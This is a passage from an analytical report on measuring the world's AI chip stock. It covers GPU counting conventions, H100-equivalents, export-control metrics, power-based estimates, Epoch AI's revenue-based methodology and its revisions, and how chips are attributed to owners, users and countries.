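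Huang also forecast 20 million GPUs for Blackwell and the first chips of the following generation, Rubin, by the end of 2026. That is 10 million packages, two and a half times Hopper's 4 million, although comparing the GPU count with Hopper's figure suggests a fivefold increase. The headline of Sun (2025), *Nvidia First Presents Next-Gen Vera Rubin Superchip*, gave the forecast as 20 million Blackwell chips, which left out Rubin and would make most readers think of packages.

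Huang had announced the new counting method seven months earlier, in a speech transcribed as *NVIDIA at GTC 2025* (2025). He said that calling a Blackwell package one GPU "was wrong", and that from Rubin onwards each die would count as a GPU. Blackwell products would keep their existing names. The first Rubin rack would be called NVLink 144, although SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, noted that it would hold 72 packages, the same number as the Blackwell rack. The rack for Rubin Ultra, a later version with four dies in each package, would be called NVLink 576.

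Huang did not use the new method consistently even in the October speech. He estimated that 16 racks would hold about 1,000, apparently meaning GPUs. Sixteen racks hold 1,152 packages and 2,304 dies, so he seems to have gone back to counting packages.

Nvidia as a whole had apparently gone back to counting packages as GPUs by March 2026. In the speech published as Nvidia's *Transcript* (2026), Huang called the first Rubin rack NVLink 72 and said the Rubin Ultra rack connects 144 GPUs. If a Rubin Ultra package still has four dies, 144 packages contain 576 dies, the number in the old name. Huang did not explain the change. "A rack of 144 GPUs" could therefore mean a Rubin rack with 72 packages in a 2025 document and a Rubin Ultra rack with 144 packages in a 2026 document.

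### H100-equivalents

The most common unit for adding unlike chips together is the H100-equivalent, or H100e. The formula is

H100e = N × S / S(H100)

where N is the number of packages, S the peak speed of one package, and S(H100) the peak speed of an H100. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *Data on AI Chip Sales*, the documentation for Epoch AI's database, specify that the speed is the peak number of dense 8-bit operations per second. "Dense" means without sparsity. Their example is Google's TPU v3, which performs 123 trillion such operations a second and counts as 0.0622 H100e. Dividing one number by the other gives 1,979 trillion for the H100, which is its dense 8-bit speed.

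An A100 performs 624 trillion operations per second and an H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so an A100 counts as 624/1,979, or about 0.3153, H100 equivalents (H100e). Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 215,200 A100s in the third quarter of 2022. Multiplying that number by 624/1,979 gives 67,855 H100e, the figure in Epoch AI's data.

The same data convert 125,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips into 84,250 H100e, counting each chip as 0.674 H100e. Elsewhere, Epoch AI puts a Trainium2 at about 66% of an H100's speed. By either figure, about 1.5 Trainium2 chips equal one H100e, but over the 1.4 million Trainium2 chips that Amazon has disclosed, the difference comes to about 20,000 H100e.

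A mistake about what counts as a chip carries over into the conversion. A B200 package performs about 4,500 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, which makes it equal to 2.27 H100e. Huang's 6 million chips are 3 million packages, or about 6.8 million H100e. Someone who read his figure as 6 million packages would get 13.6 million H100e. The extra 6.8 million is about a third of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI estimates all the chip designers it covers have ever sold.

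A chip's speed can be uncertain, especially for Chinese chips. Published 16-bit speeds for Huawei's Ascend 910B range from 280 to 400 trillion operations a second. Epoch AI doubles them to get 8-bit speeds, so one chip could count as 0.28 to 0.40 H100e. For Cambricon's Siyuan 590, Epoch AI uses a reported 8-bit speed of 512 trillion, which gives 0.26 H100e. Other reports put its 16-bit speed at 345 trillion. Doubling that would raise the chip's value to 0.35 H100e and increase any estimate of Cambricon's total by about a third.

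Epoch AI chose 8-bit speeds because it believes the leading developers now widely use 8-bit numbers to train and run models. It says the choice rarely affects the ratios between chips, because a chip usually runs twice as fast when the numbers are half as long. Google's TPU v4 is an exception. In Epoch AI's data it counts as 0.139 H100e, which corresponds to 275 trillion 8-bit operations a second, and Google lists the same speed for 16 bits. The H100's speed at 16 bits is only 989 trillion, so by that measure a TPU v4 counts as 0.278 H100e, twice as much.

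The A100's rating also depends on the number format. Its 8-bit speed is for integers, and Hopper, the H100's generation, was the first from Nvidia with special circuits for 8-bit floating-point arithmetic. A developer who trains in 8-bit floating point on H100s would have to use 16-bit numbers on A100s, which process them at 312 trillion operations a second. For that job, an A100 is worth 0.16 of an H100, half its official rating.

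### Total processing performance

US export rules use a different measure, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak speed in trillions of multiply-adds per second, added up over all its processing units. The factor of 2 converts multiply-adds into the operations that manufacturers quote. Bit length is the length of the numbers the chip multiplies. The rules use dense speeds. If a chip can work in several formats, the highest result counts.

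An H100 performs 989 trillion operations a second at 16 bits, or 494.5 trillion multiply-adds, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16, or 15,824. At 8 bits the same calculation gives 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, which differs slightly because the published speeds are rounded. An A100 has a TPP of 4,992 in both formats, just above the main cut-off of 4,800 in the October 2023 rule that introduced the measure. The A100's TPP is 31.5% of the H100's, the same ratio as in H100e.

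TPP counts an 8-bit operation as half of a 16-bit one, whereas the EU counts the two equally when it adds up training compute. The EU uses its count to judge models, which the number format barely affects. Export officials use TPP to rate hardware, and without the adjustment a chip's score would double if its maker quoted its 8-bit speed instead of its 16-bit speed.

Published TPP figures are worth checking against the chips' published speeds, because not all of them match. Epoch AI cites a report by the investment firm Bernstein that lists a TPP of 5,120 (320 × 16) for the Ascend 910B and 2,368 (296 × 8) for the H20, a slower Hopper chip that Nvidia made for China. The report also lists 4,493 for the Siyuan 590, but that chip's published speeds give 4,096 at 8-bit and 5,520 at 16-bit.

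### One fleet, four measures

Suppose a company owns 6,000 A100s, 3,000 H100s and 1,000 standalone B200s. The chip specifications are real, with speeds given in trillions of dense operations per second and power as the manufacturer's maximum for one package.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit speed | 624 | 1,979 | 4,500 |
| 16-bit speed | 312 | 989 | 2,250 |
| Power (watts) | 400 | 700 | 1,000 |

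The next table adds up the fleet in four ways.

| Measure | A100s | H100s | B200s | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packages | 6,000 (60%) | 3,000 (30%) | 1,000 (10%) | 10,000 |
| H100e at 8 bits | 1,892 (26.4%) | 3,000 (41.9%) | 2,274 (31.7%) | 7,166 |
| H100e at 16 bits | 1,893 (26.4%) | 3,000 (41.9%) | 2,275 (31.7%) | 7,168 |
| Chip power | 2.4 MW (43.6%) | 2.1 MW (38.2%) | 1.0 MW (18.2%) | 5.5 MW |

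The A100s make up 60% of the packages but only about a quarter of the computing speed, while the B200s make up a tenth of the packages and almost a third of the speed. Each chip type's share of power falls between its other two shares, because newer chips use more electricity but do more computing per watt. If three subsidiaries each owned one type of chip, the one with the A100s could truthfully claim the largest share by packages or by power, and the one with the H100s could claim the largest share by speed.

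Switching from 8 bits to 16 barely changes the result here, since all three chips run about twice as fast at 8 bits. But if 6,000 TPU v4s replaced the A100s, the TPUs would make up 14% of the fleet's H100e at 8 bits and 24% at 16.

The worst errors come from mixing formats within one calculation. Dividing the A100's 8-bit speed by the H100's 16-bit speed gives 0.63, twice the correct ratio, and would overstate the company's total by about 1,900 H100e.

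### What a speed rating leaves out

A chip's memory size does not affect its H100e value. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80, but Epoch AI groups the two together and counts each as one H100e. Chips built for speed alone can have very little memory. Nvidia now sells racks of chips developed by the startup Groq. Each of these chips has 500 megabytes of memory, while one Rubin chip has 288 gigabytes. Storing a model with a trillion one-byte parameters would take 2,000 Groq chips or four Rubins.

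Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data from its memory, often matters more than arithmetic speed when a model is generating an answer. As Huang explained in March 2025, the hardware has to read the model's parameters for each new token. A model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, requires reading 70 gigabytes per token. Nvidia lists the H100's bandwidth as 3.35 terabytes a second, so each read takes about 21 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one token, about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, takes less than a tenth of a millisecond at peak speed. With a single user, the H100's arithmetic circuits would be idle more than 99% of the time.

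This is why the H20 can run models well despite a rating of only 0.15 H100e. Nvidia lists the chip's bandwidth as 4 terabytes a second, slightly more than the H100's. In the same example, it could generate about 57 tokens a second for one user, compared with 48 for the H100.

The H20's advantage depends on how many people it serves at once. A chip can read the parameters once and use them for a whole batch of users, so a larger batch adds arithmetic but no extra reading. In this simplified example, which ignores the memory each conversation needs, the H20 stays ahead up to about 44 simultaneous users. With several hundred, the H100 would produce more than six times as many tokens as the H20. The H100 is also ahead when a model trains or reads a long document, since both take a lot of arithmetic.

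H100e also doesn't account for the links between chips. Nvidia sold the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links, for the Chinese market, and Epoch AI counts it as one full H100e. Slower links make little difference to a model that fits on one chip but can slow a training run spread over thousands of chips.

In his October speech, Huang gave an example of how better links between GPUs can improve performance. If a mixture-of-experts model with 256 experts runs on a server with eight linked GPUs, each GPU has to hold 32 experts and keep reading their parameters. In a rack with 72, each holds about four. Huang cited a SemiAnalysis benchmark in which a Blackwell GPU in such a rack had ten times the performance of an H200. The Blackwell GPU's H100e rating is only about 2.5, including the extra 10% that Epoch AI allows for Blackwell chips in these systems. The gap is too large to dismiss,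 even though Huang was promoting the product and results from a test that suits the rack may not apply to other work.

### The case for H100e

Epoch AI acknowledges that H100e is an imperfect proxy based on specifications. It argues that operations per second is still the most useful single measure because the basic purpose of an AI chip is to perform operations. A number of H100s is also easier to picture than a total in operations per second.

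A unit based on real performance would also have problems. An H20 would count as more than one H100 when serving a single user but less than a sixth of one when serving many users at once, so analysts would have to agree on a standard workload. Software updates would change the count too. Huang said in March 2026 that an Nvidia update had raised one system's output from about 700 tokens a second to nearly 5,000, so a stock of those systems measured by token output would have grown about sevenfold without any new chips.

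Peak speed also helps regulators because it sets an upper limit on how much training a fleet could do. At 16 bits and 50% utilisation, the fleet in the example would perform about 3 × 10²³ operations a day. If its owner could link all the chips efficiently, the fleet would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 33 days. H100e is a much weaker guide to how many people a company's models can serve, so an analyst using it for that purpose should at least list memory bandwidth next to it.

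### Measuring by power

Power is the better measure for questions about electricity, or when a company discloses only power, as OpenAI does. Huang argues that power is also the right basis for comparing chips, because the electricity available to a data centre limits how many it can run. On paper, a B200 performs about 1.6 times as many 8-bit operations per watt as an H100. In March 2025 Huang claimed that Blackwell systems could produce 25 times as many tokens as Hopper systems for the same power. Nvidia based that figure on simulations and included gains from software, better links and 4-bit numbers.

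A power total can refer to at least three quantities. Epoch AI's totals and the 5.5 megawatts in the fleet example both use thermal design power, roughly the most that a chip can draw continuously. A whole data centre draws about twice as much because servers, networks and cooling also need power, so the fleet would need a site of about 11 megawatts. An electricity bill shows the energy a site used, which falls when chips are idle.

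Confusing the power used by a whole data centre with the power used by its chips alone can double an estimate. If OpenAI's 0.6 gigawatts at the end of 2024 covers whole data centres, it is enough for about 430,000 H100s. Reading it as chip power alone would give about 860,000.

Even the doubling is only a rule of thumb. It implies that a 100-megawatt data centre can run about 71,000 H100s, but Huang's example of a Hopper data centre that size had 45,000.

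Converting a site's power into computing speed also requires knowing which chips it uses. If half of a one-gigawatt site's power goes to the chips, it can run 1.25 million A100s, or about 390,000 H100e. With H100s, the same site would have about 710,000 H100e, and with B200s about 1.14 million. An analyst who knows only that a company has a gigawatt could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost three. To narrow that range, the analyst has to estimate how many chips of each model the company has bought.

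## Building a chip stock from sales figures

Few chip companies publish unit numbers, so estimates of the stock usually start by dividing revenue by the price per chip. Epoch AI has made such estimates for six chip designers and published its method. It is hard to establish which products the revenue came from, what each chip sold for and when the sale took place.

### From Nvidia's revenue to a number of chips

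Epoch AI's *Methodology* starts from the revenue of Nvidia's data-centre division, which sells all of the company's mainstream AI chips. Nvidia splits this revenue into compute and networking (the cables, switches and other parts that connect chips), and the estimate uses only the compute revenue.

| Nvidia's fiscal year | Approximate months | Data-centre revenue | Compute revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
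| 2023 | February 2022 to January 2023 | $15.0 billion | $11.3 billion |
| 2024 | February 2023 to January 2024 | $47.5 billion | $38.9 billion |
| 2025 | February 2024 to January 2025 | $115.3 billion | $102.3 billion |
| 2026, first three quarters | February to October 2025 | $131.4 billion | $111.0 billion |

Nvidia gave no such split for fiscal 2023, so Epoch AI assumed that compute made up 75%.

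The next step is to divide each quarter's compute revenue among products. Nvidia's executives don't give a regular breakdown, but their comments to investors allow a rough one. For example, they said Blackwell brought in $11 billion in the quarter ending in January 2025 and nearly 70% of compute revenue in the following quarter. Epoch AI fills the gaps with its own estimates. It also counts the H200 with the H100 and the B100 with the B200, and ignores the L40, a less powerful data-centre chip.

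Nvidia publishes no price list for these chips, so prices come from press reports and analysts. Epoch AI uses a price range for each product and year, such as $27,000 to $35,000 for a Hopper chip in 2023 and $22,000 to $30,000 in 2025. The range for a B200 is $33,000 to $42,000.

For example, the $11 billion of Blackwell revenue includes about $10.7 billion from hardware, since hardware makes up about 97% of compute revenue. The geometric mean of the B200's price range is about $37,200, so Nvidia sold roughly 287,000 packages. The fiscal quarter ran from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025, and 65 of its 91 days fell in 2024. If sales ran at a constant rate, about 205,000 of the packages were sold in the last calendar quarter of 2024 and 82,000 in January. Epoch AI's data give 201,198 for that calendar quarter, with a 90% range of 171,886 to 234,850.

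Blackwell sales were rising steeply, so a constant rate probably puts too few of them in January and too many in 2024. The error is reversed for the H20, the slower chip for China. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April 2025, or about 400,000 chips at Epoch AI's middle price of $11,400. A constant rate puts about 120,000 of them in April, even though the US government blocked the exports that month.

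### Revenue from things other than chips

Compute revenue also includes software and cloud services. These brought in about $2 billion of the roughly $100 billion total in 2024, so Epoch AI assumes that hardware accounts for 95% to 99% of compute revenue.

Servers are a bigger complication because Nvidia sells some of its chips inside complete machines, whose price also covers processors, memory, power supplies and a case. In one analyst's breakdown, the price of a server with eight H100s was about 38% higher than that of the eight chips alone. If Nvidia sold every H100 this way, dividing its revenue by the price of a bare chip would overstate the count by about 38%.

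The real effect is smaller because companies such as Dell and Supermicro assemble most of the servers. A 2023 article estimated that Nvidia's own H100 servers accounted for 20% of its data-centre revenue. With a 38% premium, the parts other than chips would be about 5.5% of that revenue. Instead of subtracting them, Epoch AI sets its price ranges somewhat higher and wider than the reported chip prices, which has a similar effect.

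The opposite mistake is to use the price of a whole rack. SemiAnalysis puts a rack of 72 Blackwell packages at $3.2 million to $3.5 million, or $44,000 to $49,000 per package. Part of that money counts as networking revenue, and some of the rest goes to other suppliers. Dividing compute revenue by this per-package price would give about 20% fewer chips than dividing it by Epoch AI's B200 price.

### Checking the model against Nvidia's count

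Nvidia's statement of October 2025 allows a rare check on the whole calculation. Both columns below exclude China, and the Blackwell figures count packages.

| | Nvidia | Epoch AI's model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper chips | 4 million | 4.3 million |
| Blackwell chips | 3 million | 2.54 million |
| Hopper revenue | $100 billion | $126 billion |
| Revenue per Hopper chip | $25,000 | about $29,300 |

Nvidia's figures and the model give similar totals for the two generations combined, at 7 million and 6.84 million. The gap is wider in computing power, with the model about 7% below Nvidia's figures, because the model counts fewer Blackwell packages and each one is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s.

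Rounding could explain the Hopper count, since 4.3 million rounds to 4 million, but it could explain the revenue only if Huang rounded very loosely. Epoch AI considers other reasons for the extra $26 billion. The model may include server parts or software that Huang left out, or count revenue from the A100 or Blackwell as Hopper revenue. It also counts L40 sales as Hopper revenue, but one analyst forecast L40 sales of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2023, and Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that they came close to $20 billion.

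The Blackwell gap is too large to come from rounding. The model's 2.54 million packages contain about 5.1 million dies, and a chief executive is unlikely to round that up to 6 million. Epoch AI suggests that the model attributes too little revenue to Blackwell, that Nvidia sold more of the cheaper versions than the model assumes, or that the assumed prices are too high.

The explanations based on price fit the revenue figures better. In the model, an average Blackwell package costs about $39,000, so 3 million of them would have cost $118 billion. The earlier ceiling of about $41,000 per package, or $122 billion in all, was calculated as if all of Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025 came from Blackwell. But $4.6 billion of it came from H20s in a single quarter, and Epoch AI's data also imply sales of about 530,000 Hopper chips in those nine months, worth nearly $14 billion.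 That leaves at most $104 billion for Blackwell, or about $35,000 per package, which is near the bottom of the price range for the B200 and below the newer B300's range of $38,000 to $49,000. Moving revenue from Hopper to Blackwell could therefore close only part of the gap.

The agreement on Hopper is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI adjusted its model to match Nvidia's disclosure and so can't use the model to confirm it. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 the team found a bug that had made its code use higher prices for 2024 and 2025 than intended. The corrected model produced more Hopper chips than Nvidia said it had shipped, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total hardly changed. Epoch AI seems not to have made such an adjustment for Blackwell, where the model fell short, so the Blackwell count is the better test of the model.

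### Google, AMD and Cambricon

Google uses its TPU chips itself and publishes no sales figures for them. It buys them through Broadcom, which reports its revenue from AI chips and networking as a single figure. In Broadcom's fiscal 2024 that revenue was $12.2 billion, and its executives said that custom AI chips made up 65% to 70% of it, or $8 billion to $8.5 billion. Because Broadcom's chief executive sits on Meta's board, Meta disclosed its spending with Broadcom, which was $987 million. Subtracting that leaves about $7 billion to $7.5 billion for Google.

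No public price exists for the chips, so Epoch AI builds one from the cost of the silicon, memory, packaging and other parts. It then adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost / (1 − gross margin)

If a chip costs $5,000 to make, Google pays $10,000 for it at a 50% margin and about $14,300 at 65%, the low and high ends of Epoch AI's range. A billion dollars would buy 100,000 chips at the lower price and 70,000 at the higher.

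The mix of chip models affects computing power even more. For a billion dollars, Google could buy about 370,000 of the older v5e chips, equal in computing power to about 74,000 H100s, or about 244,000 of the newer v6e chips, equal to about 226,000 H100s. In January 2026, Epoch AI revised its estimates of the mix and of Broadcom's margins after experts advised it that Google switches to new models faster than Epoch AI had assumed. Its estimate of the number of TPUs rose by only 5%, but its estimate of their computing power rose by 36%.

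AMD sells its AI chips openly but reports their revenue in the same division as ordinary server processors. Its executives said AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024. For the second quarter of 2025, Epoch AI has to assume that AI chips made up between 25% and 40% of the division's $3.24 billion in revenue, so the revenue estimate alone ranges from $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion.

Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer, does publish unit numbers. Its annual report for 2025 gives sales of 117,436 chips across all products. Epoch AI subtracts about 7,200 cheap chips for small devices, which leaves about 110,000 of the Siyuan 590, Cambricon's main AI chip.

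To find the price of the cheap chips, Epoch AI calculates that Cambricon sold 38,943 chips in 2024 and produced 25,042, then treats the difference as cheap chips. This is a mistake, because Epoch AI describes both figures as covering all products, so the difference should be chips sold from inventory. The result may still be about right, since other analysts also put 2024 Siyuan 590 shipments at 25,000 to 26,000. The mistake would matter little for 2025, because counting every chip as a Siyuan 590 would raise that year's figure by less than 7%.

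### Huawei's chips in 2025

Epoch AI has no revenue model for Huawei and relies on other people's estimates. For 2025 these differ by a factor of four.

| Source | Ascend 910B | Ascend 910C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Commerce Department | No split | No split | 200,000 |
| Bernstein | 350,000 | 350,000 | 700,000 |
| SemiAnalysis | 152,000 | 653,000 | 805,000 |
| Epoch AI's choice | 200,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 |

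Bloomberg also reported about 300,000 of the 910C, the newer and faster chip, but gave no figure for the 910B.

The lowest and highest totals may both be right, because they may count different chips. Epoch AI suggests that the Commerce Department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Until the US government tightened its controls, Huawei also used dies from TSMC and imported memory. Officials need the narrower count to estimate how many chips China can make without foreign parts. To estimate how many chips Chinese companies hold, they need the wider count, and an average of the two would not help with either estimate.

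Bernstein's and SemiAnalysis's chip totals differ by 15%, but SemiAnalysis expects many more of the faster chips. At Epoch AI's conversion rates, SemiAnalysis's total equals about 550,000 H100s and Bernstein's about 390,000, a difference of more than 40%. Epoch AI follows SemiAnalysis because its work is more detailed, and estimates 530,000, with a 90% range of 450,000 to 620,000. That range excludes Bernstein's estimate and seems too narrow for a figure that rests mostly on one firm's work. Epoch AI describes its unit ranges for Huawei as "relatively unprincipled" in the notes to its data.

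Epoch AI also divides Huawei's annual totals evenly among the four quarters. The resulting series is flat within each year and jumps in January, so it cannot show when in the year Huawei's output grew.

### The Trainium2 revision

When Epoch AI released its database on 8 January 2026, it was least confident in its estimate for Amazon's Trainium2. The version of *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) posted that month estimates that 2 million to 3 million of these chips were delivered by the end of 2025, with a best estimate of 2.5 million.

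Amazon had published neither sales nor revenue for Trainium2, so the team used satellite images and Amazon's statements to estimate that two data centres serving Anthropic, in Indiana and Mississippi, held 1.3 million of the chips. They judged that this was about half of all Trainium2 chips, partly because Amazon's revenue from renting them out had grown by 150% in the quarter after the sites opened. The team also had a Morgan Stanley forecast, based on packaging capacity, that manufacturers would produce 1.1 million to 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, but they thought it looked too low.

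On 5 February, Amazon reported in its fourth-quarter results that "Trainium2 is fully subscribed with 1.4 million chips landed". Epoch AI cut its Trainium2 estimate to 1.4 million on 23 March. Its earlier estimate had been 1.8 times the true figure, which was below the published range of 2 million to 3 million.

Two errors compounded each other. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites held just over a million chips at the end of 2025, instead of 1.3 million. If Amazon's total was 1.4 million, the sites also held about 74% of all Trainium2 chips, rather than the assumed half. The error in the share had the larger effect, and satellite images could not have prevented it, because counting the chips at two sites gives a minimum for the whole fleet but doesn't show how many are elsewhere.

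Amazon's number is ambiguous in two ways. First, "landed" could mean delivered or already running. "Fully subscribed" suggests running, in which case any chips awaiting installation would add to the total. Second, the statement appeared outside the quarterly accounts, so it probably describes the stock on 5 February rather than 31 December. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for a separate dataset, on chip components, projects about 390,000 Trainium2 chips for the first quarter of 2026. At that pace, 156,000 would have arrived between New Year and the announcement, and the stock at the end of December would have been about 1.24 million. Since the first ambiguity could raise the estimate and the second could lower it, Epoch AI keeps 1.4 million for the end of 2025 and suggests a margin of about 10%.

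The revision removed the equivalent of about 740,000 H100s, or 5% of the world total reported in The Decoder's article *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Proportionally, it changed the estimate for Amazon far more. Anyone who downloaded the data before late March and has not updated it still has the old figure, along with a note expressing relative confidence that shipments exceeded 2 million.

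### From wafer to working chip

A chip passes through several stages between the factory and its first use, and analysts have data on different stages. The first three timings below come from Epoch AI's work on components, and the last comes from its estimate of OpenAI's chips.

| Stage | Timing relative to sale | What a count at this stage includes |
|---|---|---|
| Finished wafer | About 10 weeks before | Dies that will fail tests or packaging |
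| Start of packaging | About 8 weeks before | Packages that will fail |
| Finished goods | Up to several quarters before | Chips without a buyer, or barred from export |
| Sale | | Chips in transit or in boxes |
| Operation | Several months after | Working chips only |

Epoch AI aims to count chips once a customer has received them, but its data don't always reflect that stage. Its Nvidia figures are based on recorded revenue, its TPU figures are based on what Broadcom has manufactured, and its Trainium2 figure depends on what Amazon meant by "landed".

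When the industry is growing, counting chips at an earlier stage gives a larger stock. Suppose that the stock doubles every seven months and that chips go into operation three months after they are sold. On any given day, for every 100 chips in operation, customers would have bought about 135, and factories would have finished the wafers for about 169.

Some chips have been made but not sold. According to a Reuters report that Epoch AI uses, Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, probably intended for China. In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia sold about that many Hopper chips outside China from January to late October that year. The export ban on the H20 left another 600,000 to 700,000 finished chips without buyers. An estimate based on sales omits all of these unsold chips, which an estimate based on factory output would include.

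To estimate the number of chips in inventory, analysts divide its value by production cost rather than sale price, because companies record inventory at what it cost to produce. Epoch AI estimates that an H200 costs $3,480 to make, so 700,000 of them appear in Nvidia's accounts as about $2.4 billion. Dividing that by a sale price of $25,600 would give fewer than 100,000 chips.

### Failed and retired chips

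Chips that fail during production never enter a count based on sales, since nobody buys them. They do affect a count based on wafers. Epoch AI calculates

chips = wafers × chips per wafer × die yield × packaging yield

where each yield is the share that passes its tests. At advanced factories 50% to 85% of dies pass, and established packaging methods succeed 95% to 99% of the time. A failed package usually ruins the die and the memory inside it. Suppose a factory finishes 10,000 wafers with room for 60 single-die chips on each. The output could be anywhere from 285,000 to 505,000 good chips, depending on the yields.

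Epoch AI's total includes chips that have broken or become obsolete since delivery. Epoch AI assumes that a chip lasts about three to six years and argues that old chips matter little because the stock is growing. Its own data support this for computing power. The roughly 700,000 A100s sold in 2022 equal only 221,000 H100s, so scrapping all of them would cut a world total of 15 million H100 equivalents by 1.5%.

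This argument gets weaker as growth slows. If the stock grows 3.3-fold a year, chips more than three years old provide about 3% of its computing power. At 2.5-fold a year, they provide more than 6%. Retirement also matters more when packages are counted, because an A100 then counts as much as a B300. The same is true for an owner that bought early and has added little since. If an inspector finds fewer A100s than the sales records suggest, the company may have replaced them.

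### Fiscal quarters and calendar dates

Nvidia's fiscal year runs about eleven months ahead of the calendar. Its fiscal 2025 ended on 26 January 2025, so nearly all of the $102.3 billion in compute revenue for that year was earned in 2024. Broadcom's fiscal year runs about two months ahead, and its fourth quarter of fiscal 2025 ended on 2 November. Adding Nvidia's fourth quarter to Broadcom's therefore combines periods that end almost three months apart.

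In January 2026, Epoch AI fitted a trend to all sales since 2022 and found that they grew 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock built from them grows at the same rate. Two figures for the same stock dated m months apart then differ by a factor of 2^(m/7). The stock on 31 January would be 10% larger than on 31 December, and a two-month gap would add 22%. If sales doubled every nine months instead, a two-month gap would still add 17%.

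When Epoch AI released its database in January 2026, Nvidia's latest available results ran only to 26 October 2025, so anyone who took the Nvidia total as the stock at the end of 2025 left out more than two months of sales.

The data mark such quarters as incomplete, but a reader who misses the label will see B300s fall from 541,067 in the third quarter of 2025 to 180,066 in the fourth. The fourth-quarter figure covers only the 26 days up to the end of Nvidia's fiscal quarter. At the same rate, the total for the full 92 days would be about 637,000, an 18% increase over the third quarter. Huawei's and Amazon's entries for the fourth quarter cover all three months, so comparing the companies directly would also greatly understate Nvidia's share.

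### Coverage and the latest releases

The data begin in early 2022 for Nvidia, in late 2022 for Google, and in 2024 for the other designers. A cumulative total therefore leaves out every AMD, Huawei and Amazon chip sold before 2024. Epoch AI considers the omission minor, because these companies accounted for less than 10% of production as of early 2024.

That percentage applies to a total accumulated since 2022. In the first quarter of 2024 alone, the designers added that year supplied about a quarter of the computing power in the January data. Adding them makes total sales appear to rise by 73% from the previous quarter, while sales for Nvidia and Google alone rose by 30%. The 73% includes the old Trainium2 estimate, so the current data would show a somewhat smaller jump. Comparing quarters before and after the change requires leaving out the added designers.

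In its releases since January, Epoch AI has lowered its estimate for Trainium2, raised its estimate of TPUs' computing power, and added Cambricon. It has also moved its tables from fiscal to calendar quarters. This makes them easier to compare, but readers who don't check the documentation won't see the constant-rate assumption.

The estimated doubling time has also changed, from seven months to nine. The new estimate, equivalent to the 2.5-fold annual growth cited earlier, appeared in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* in October 2026. The change does not by itself mean that growth slowed in 2026, because the new trend starts in 2024 and so leaves out 2023, when quarterly sales grew at a rate of about sixfold a year. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations. Nvidia had recorded no revenue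 from its new Rubin chips by the end of its fiscal quarter in July.

Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the second, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Google and Broadcom recently agreed to sell TPUs to other companies, including Anthropic, so analysts can no longer assume that Google owns every TPU or tell from shipment counts alone who has the chips.

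## Dividing the stock among owners, users and countries

Sales figures show roughly how many AI chips the world has, but not who owns, uses or houses them. A chip may also be in a different country from its owner's headquarters. An electricity planner needs to know where the chips are, while an official who wants to know which companies could train a powerful model needs to know who uses them.

### One hundred chips in Malaysia

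In a hypothetical case, a US cloud company owns 100 chips, keeps them in a data centre in Malaysia and rents them all to a Chinese firm.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Who owns the chips? | The cloud company |
| Where is the owner's headquarters? | The United States |
| Where do the chips stand? | Malaysia |
| Who uses them? | A Chinese firm |

If a US company owns 100 chips in Malaysia and Chinese firms use all of them, three countries can each report the same 100 chips. A count by the owner's headquarters assigns them to the United States, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, and a count by user assigns them to China. Adding the US and Malaysian counts gives 200 chips, and including the Chinese count gives 300.

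The chips could also be left out of all three countries' counts if American officials counted only chips on US soil while Malaysia and China counted only chips owned by their own companies. National figures can be added safely only if every country counts chips on the same basis.

Even ownership can be unclear, because outside investors own part of some data centres and other centres serve as collateral for loans. Epoch AI therefore assigns chips to the company that controls them, without applying strict legal criteria, and advises against using its figures to value a company's assets.

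Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) reports that, as of April 2026, US export controls generally allowed rentals like the one in the example if the cloud company screened the customer and the use. That changed on 16 November, when new rules barred advanced US chips from foreign data centres that serve Chinese customers remotely, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). To enforce such a ban, officials need to know who uses the chips, as well as who owns them or where they are.

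### Epoch AI's owners and users

Epoch AI estimates ownership by dividing total chip sales among buyers. It assigns Google's and Amazon's own chips to those two companies and all of Huawei's to China. Nvidia's chips are harder to assign because the company has many customers and rarely says how much each one buys. Analysts estimate that Microsoft accounted for about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue through 2024. Data-centre products made up about 88% of that revenue, so Microsoft's share of data-centre sales was about 21%, assuming it bought only data-centre products. For 2025, Epoch AI keeps Microsoft's share at 21% and estimates about 13% for Meta, about 9% each for Amazon and Google, and 7% to 8% for Oracle.

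It checks these shares against Nvidia's comments to investors, which are easy to misread because they cover different groups of customers. Nvidia said that "large cloud service providers" brought in about 50% of data-centre revenue in the quarter ending in July 2025, and that "hyperscalers" brought in slightly over 50% in the quarter ending in January 2026. The first group apparently consists of Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. The second also includes Meta, which has no cloud business. With Meta included, the earlier figure would have been about 60%, so the five companies' share fell.

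These five companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page. An Epoch AI newsletter puts the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. A double count may explain the difference. Until mid-April 2026, Epoch AI counted Oracle's Nvidia chips both under Oracle and in the "Other" category, which added about 1 million H100e, or 5%, to the world total. If the five companies owned 14.2 million of 20 million H100e, their share would be 71%. With the extra million in the total, it would be 68%.

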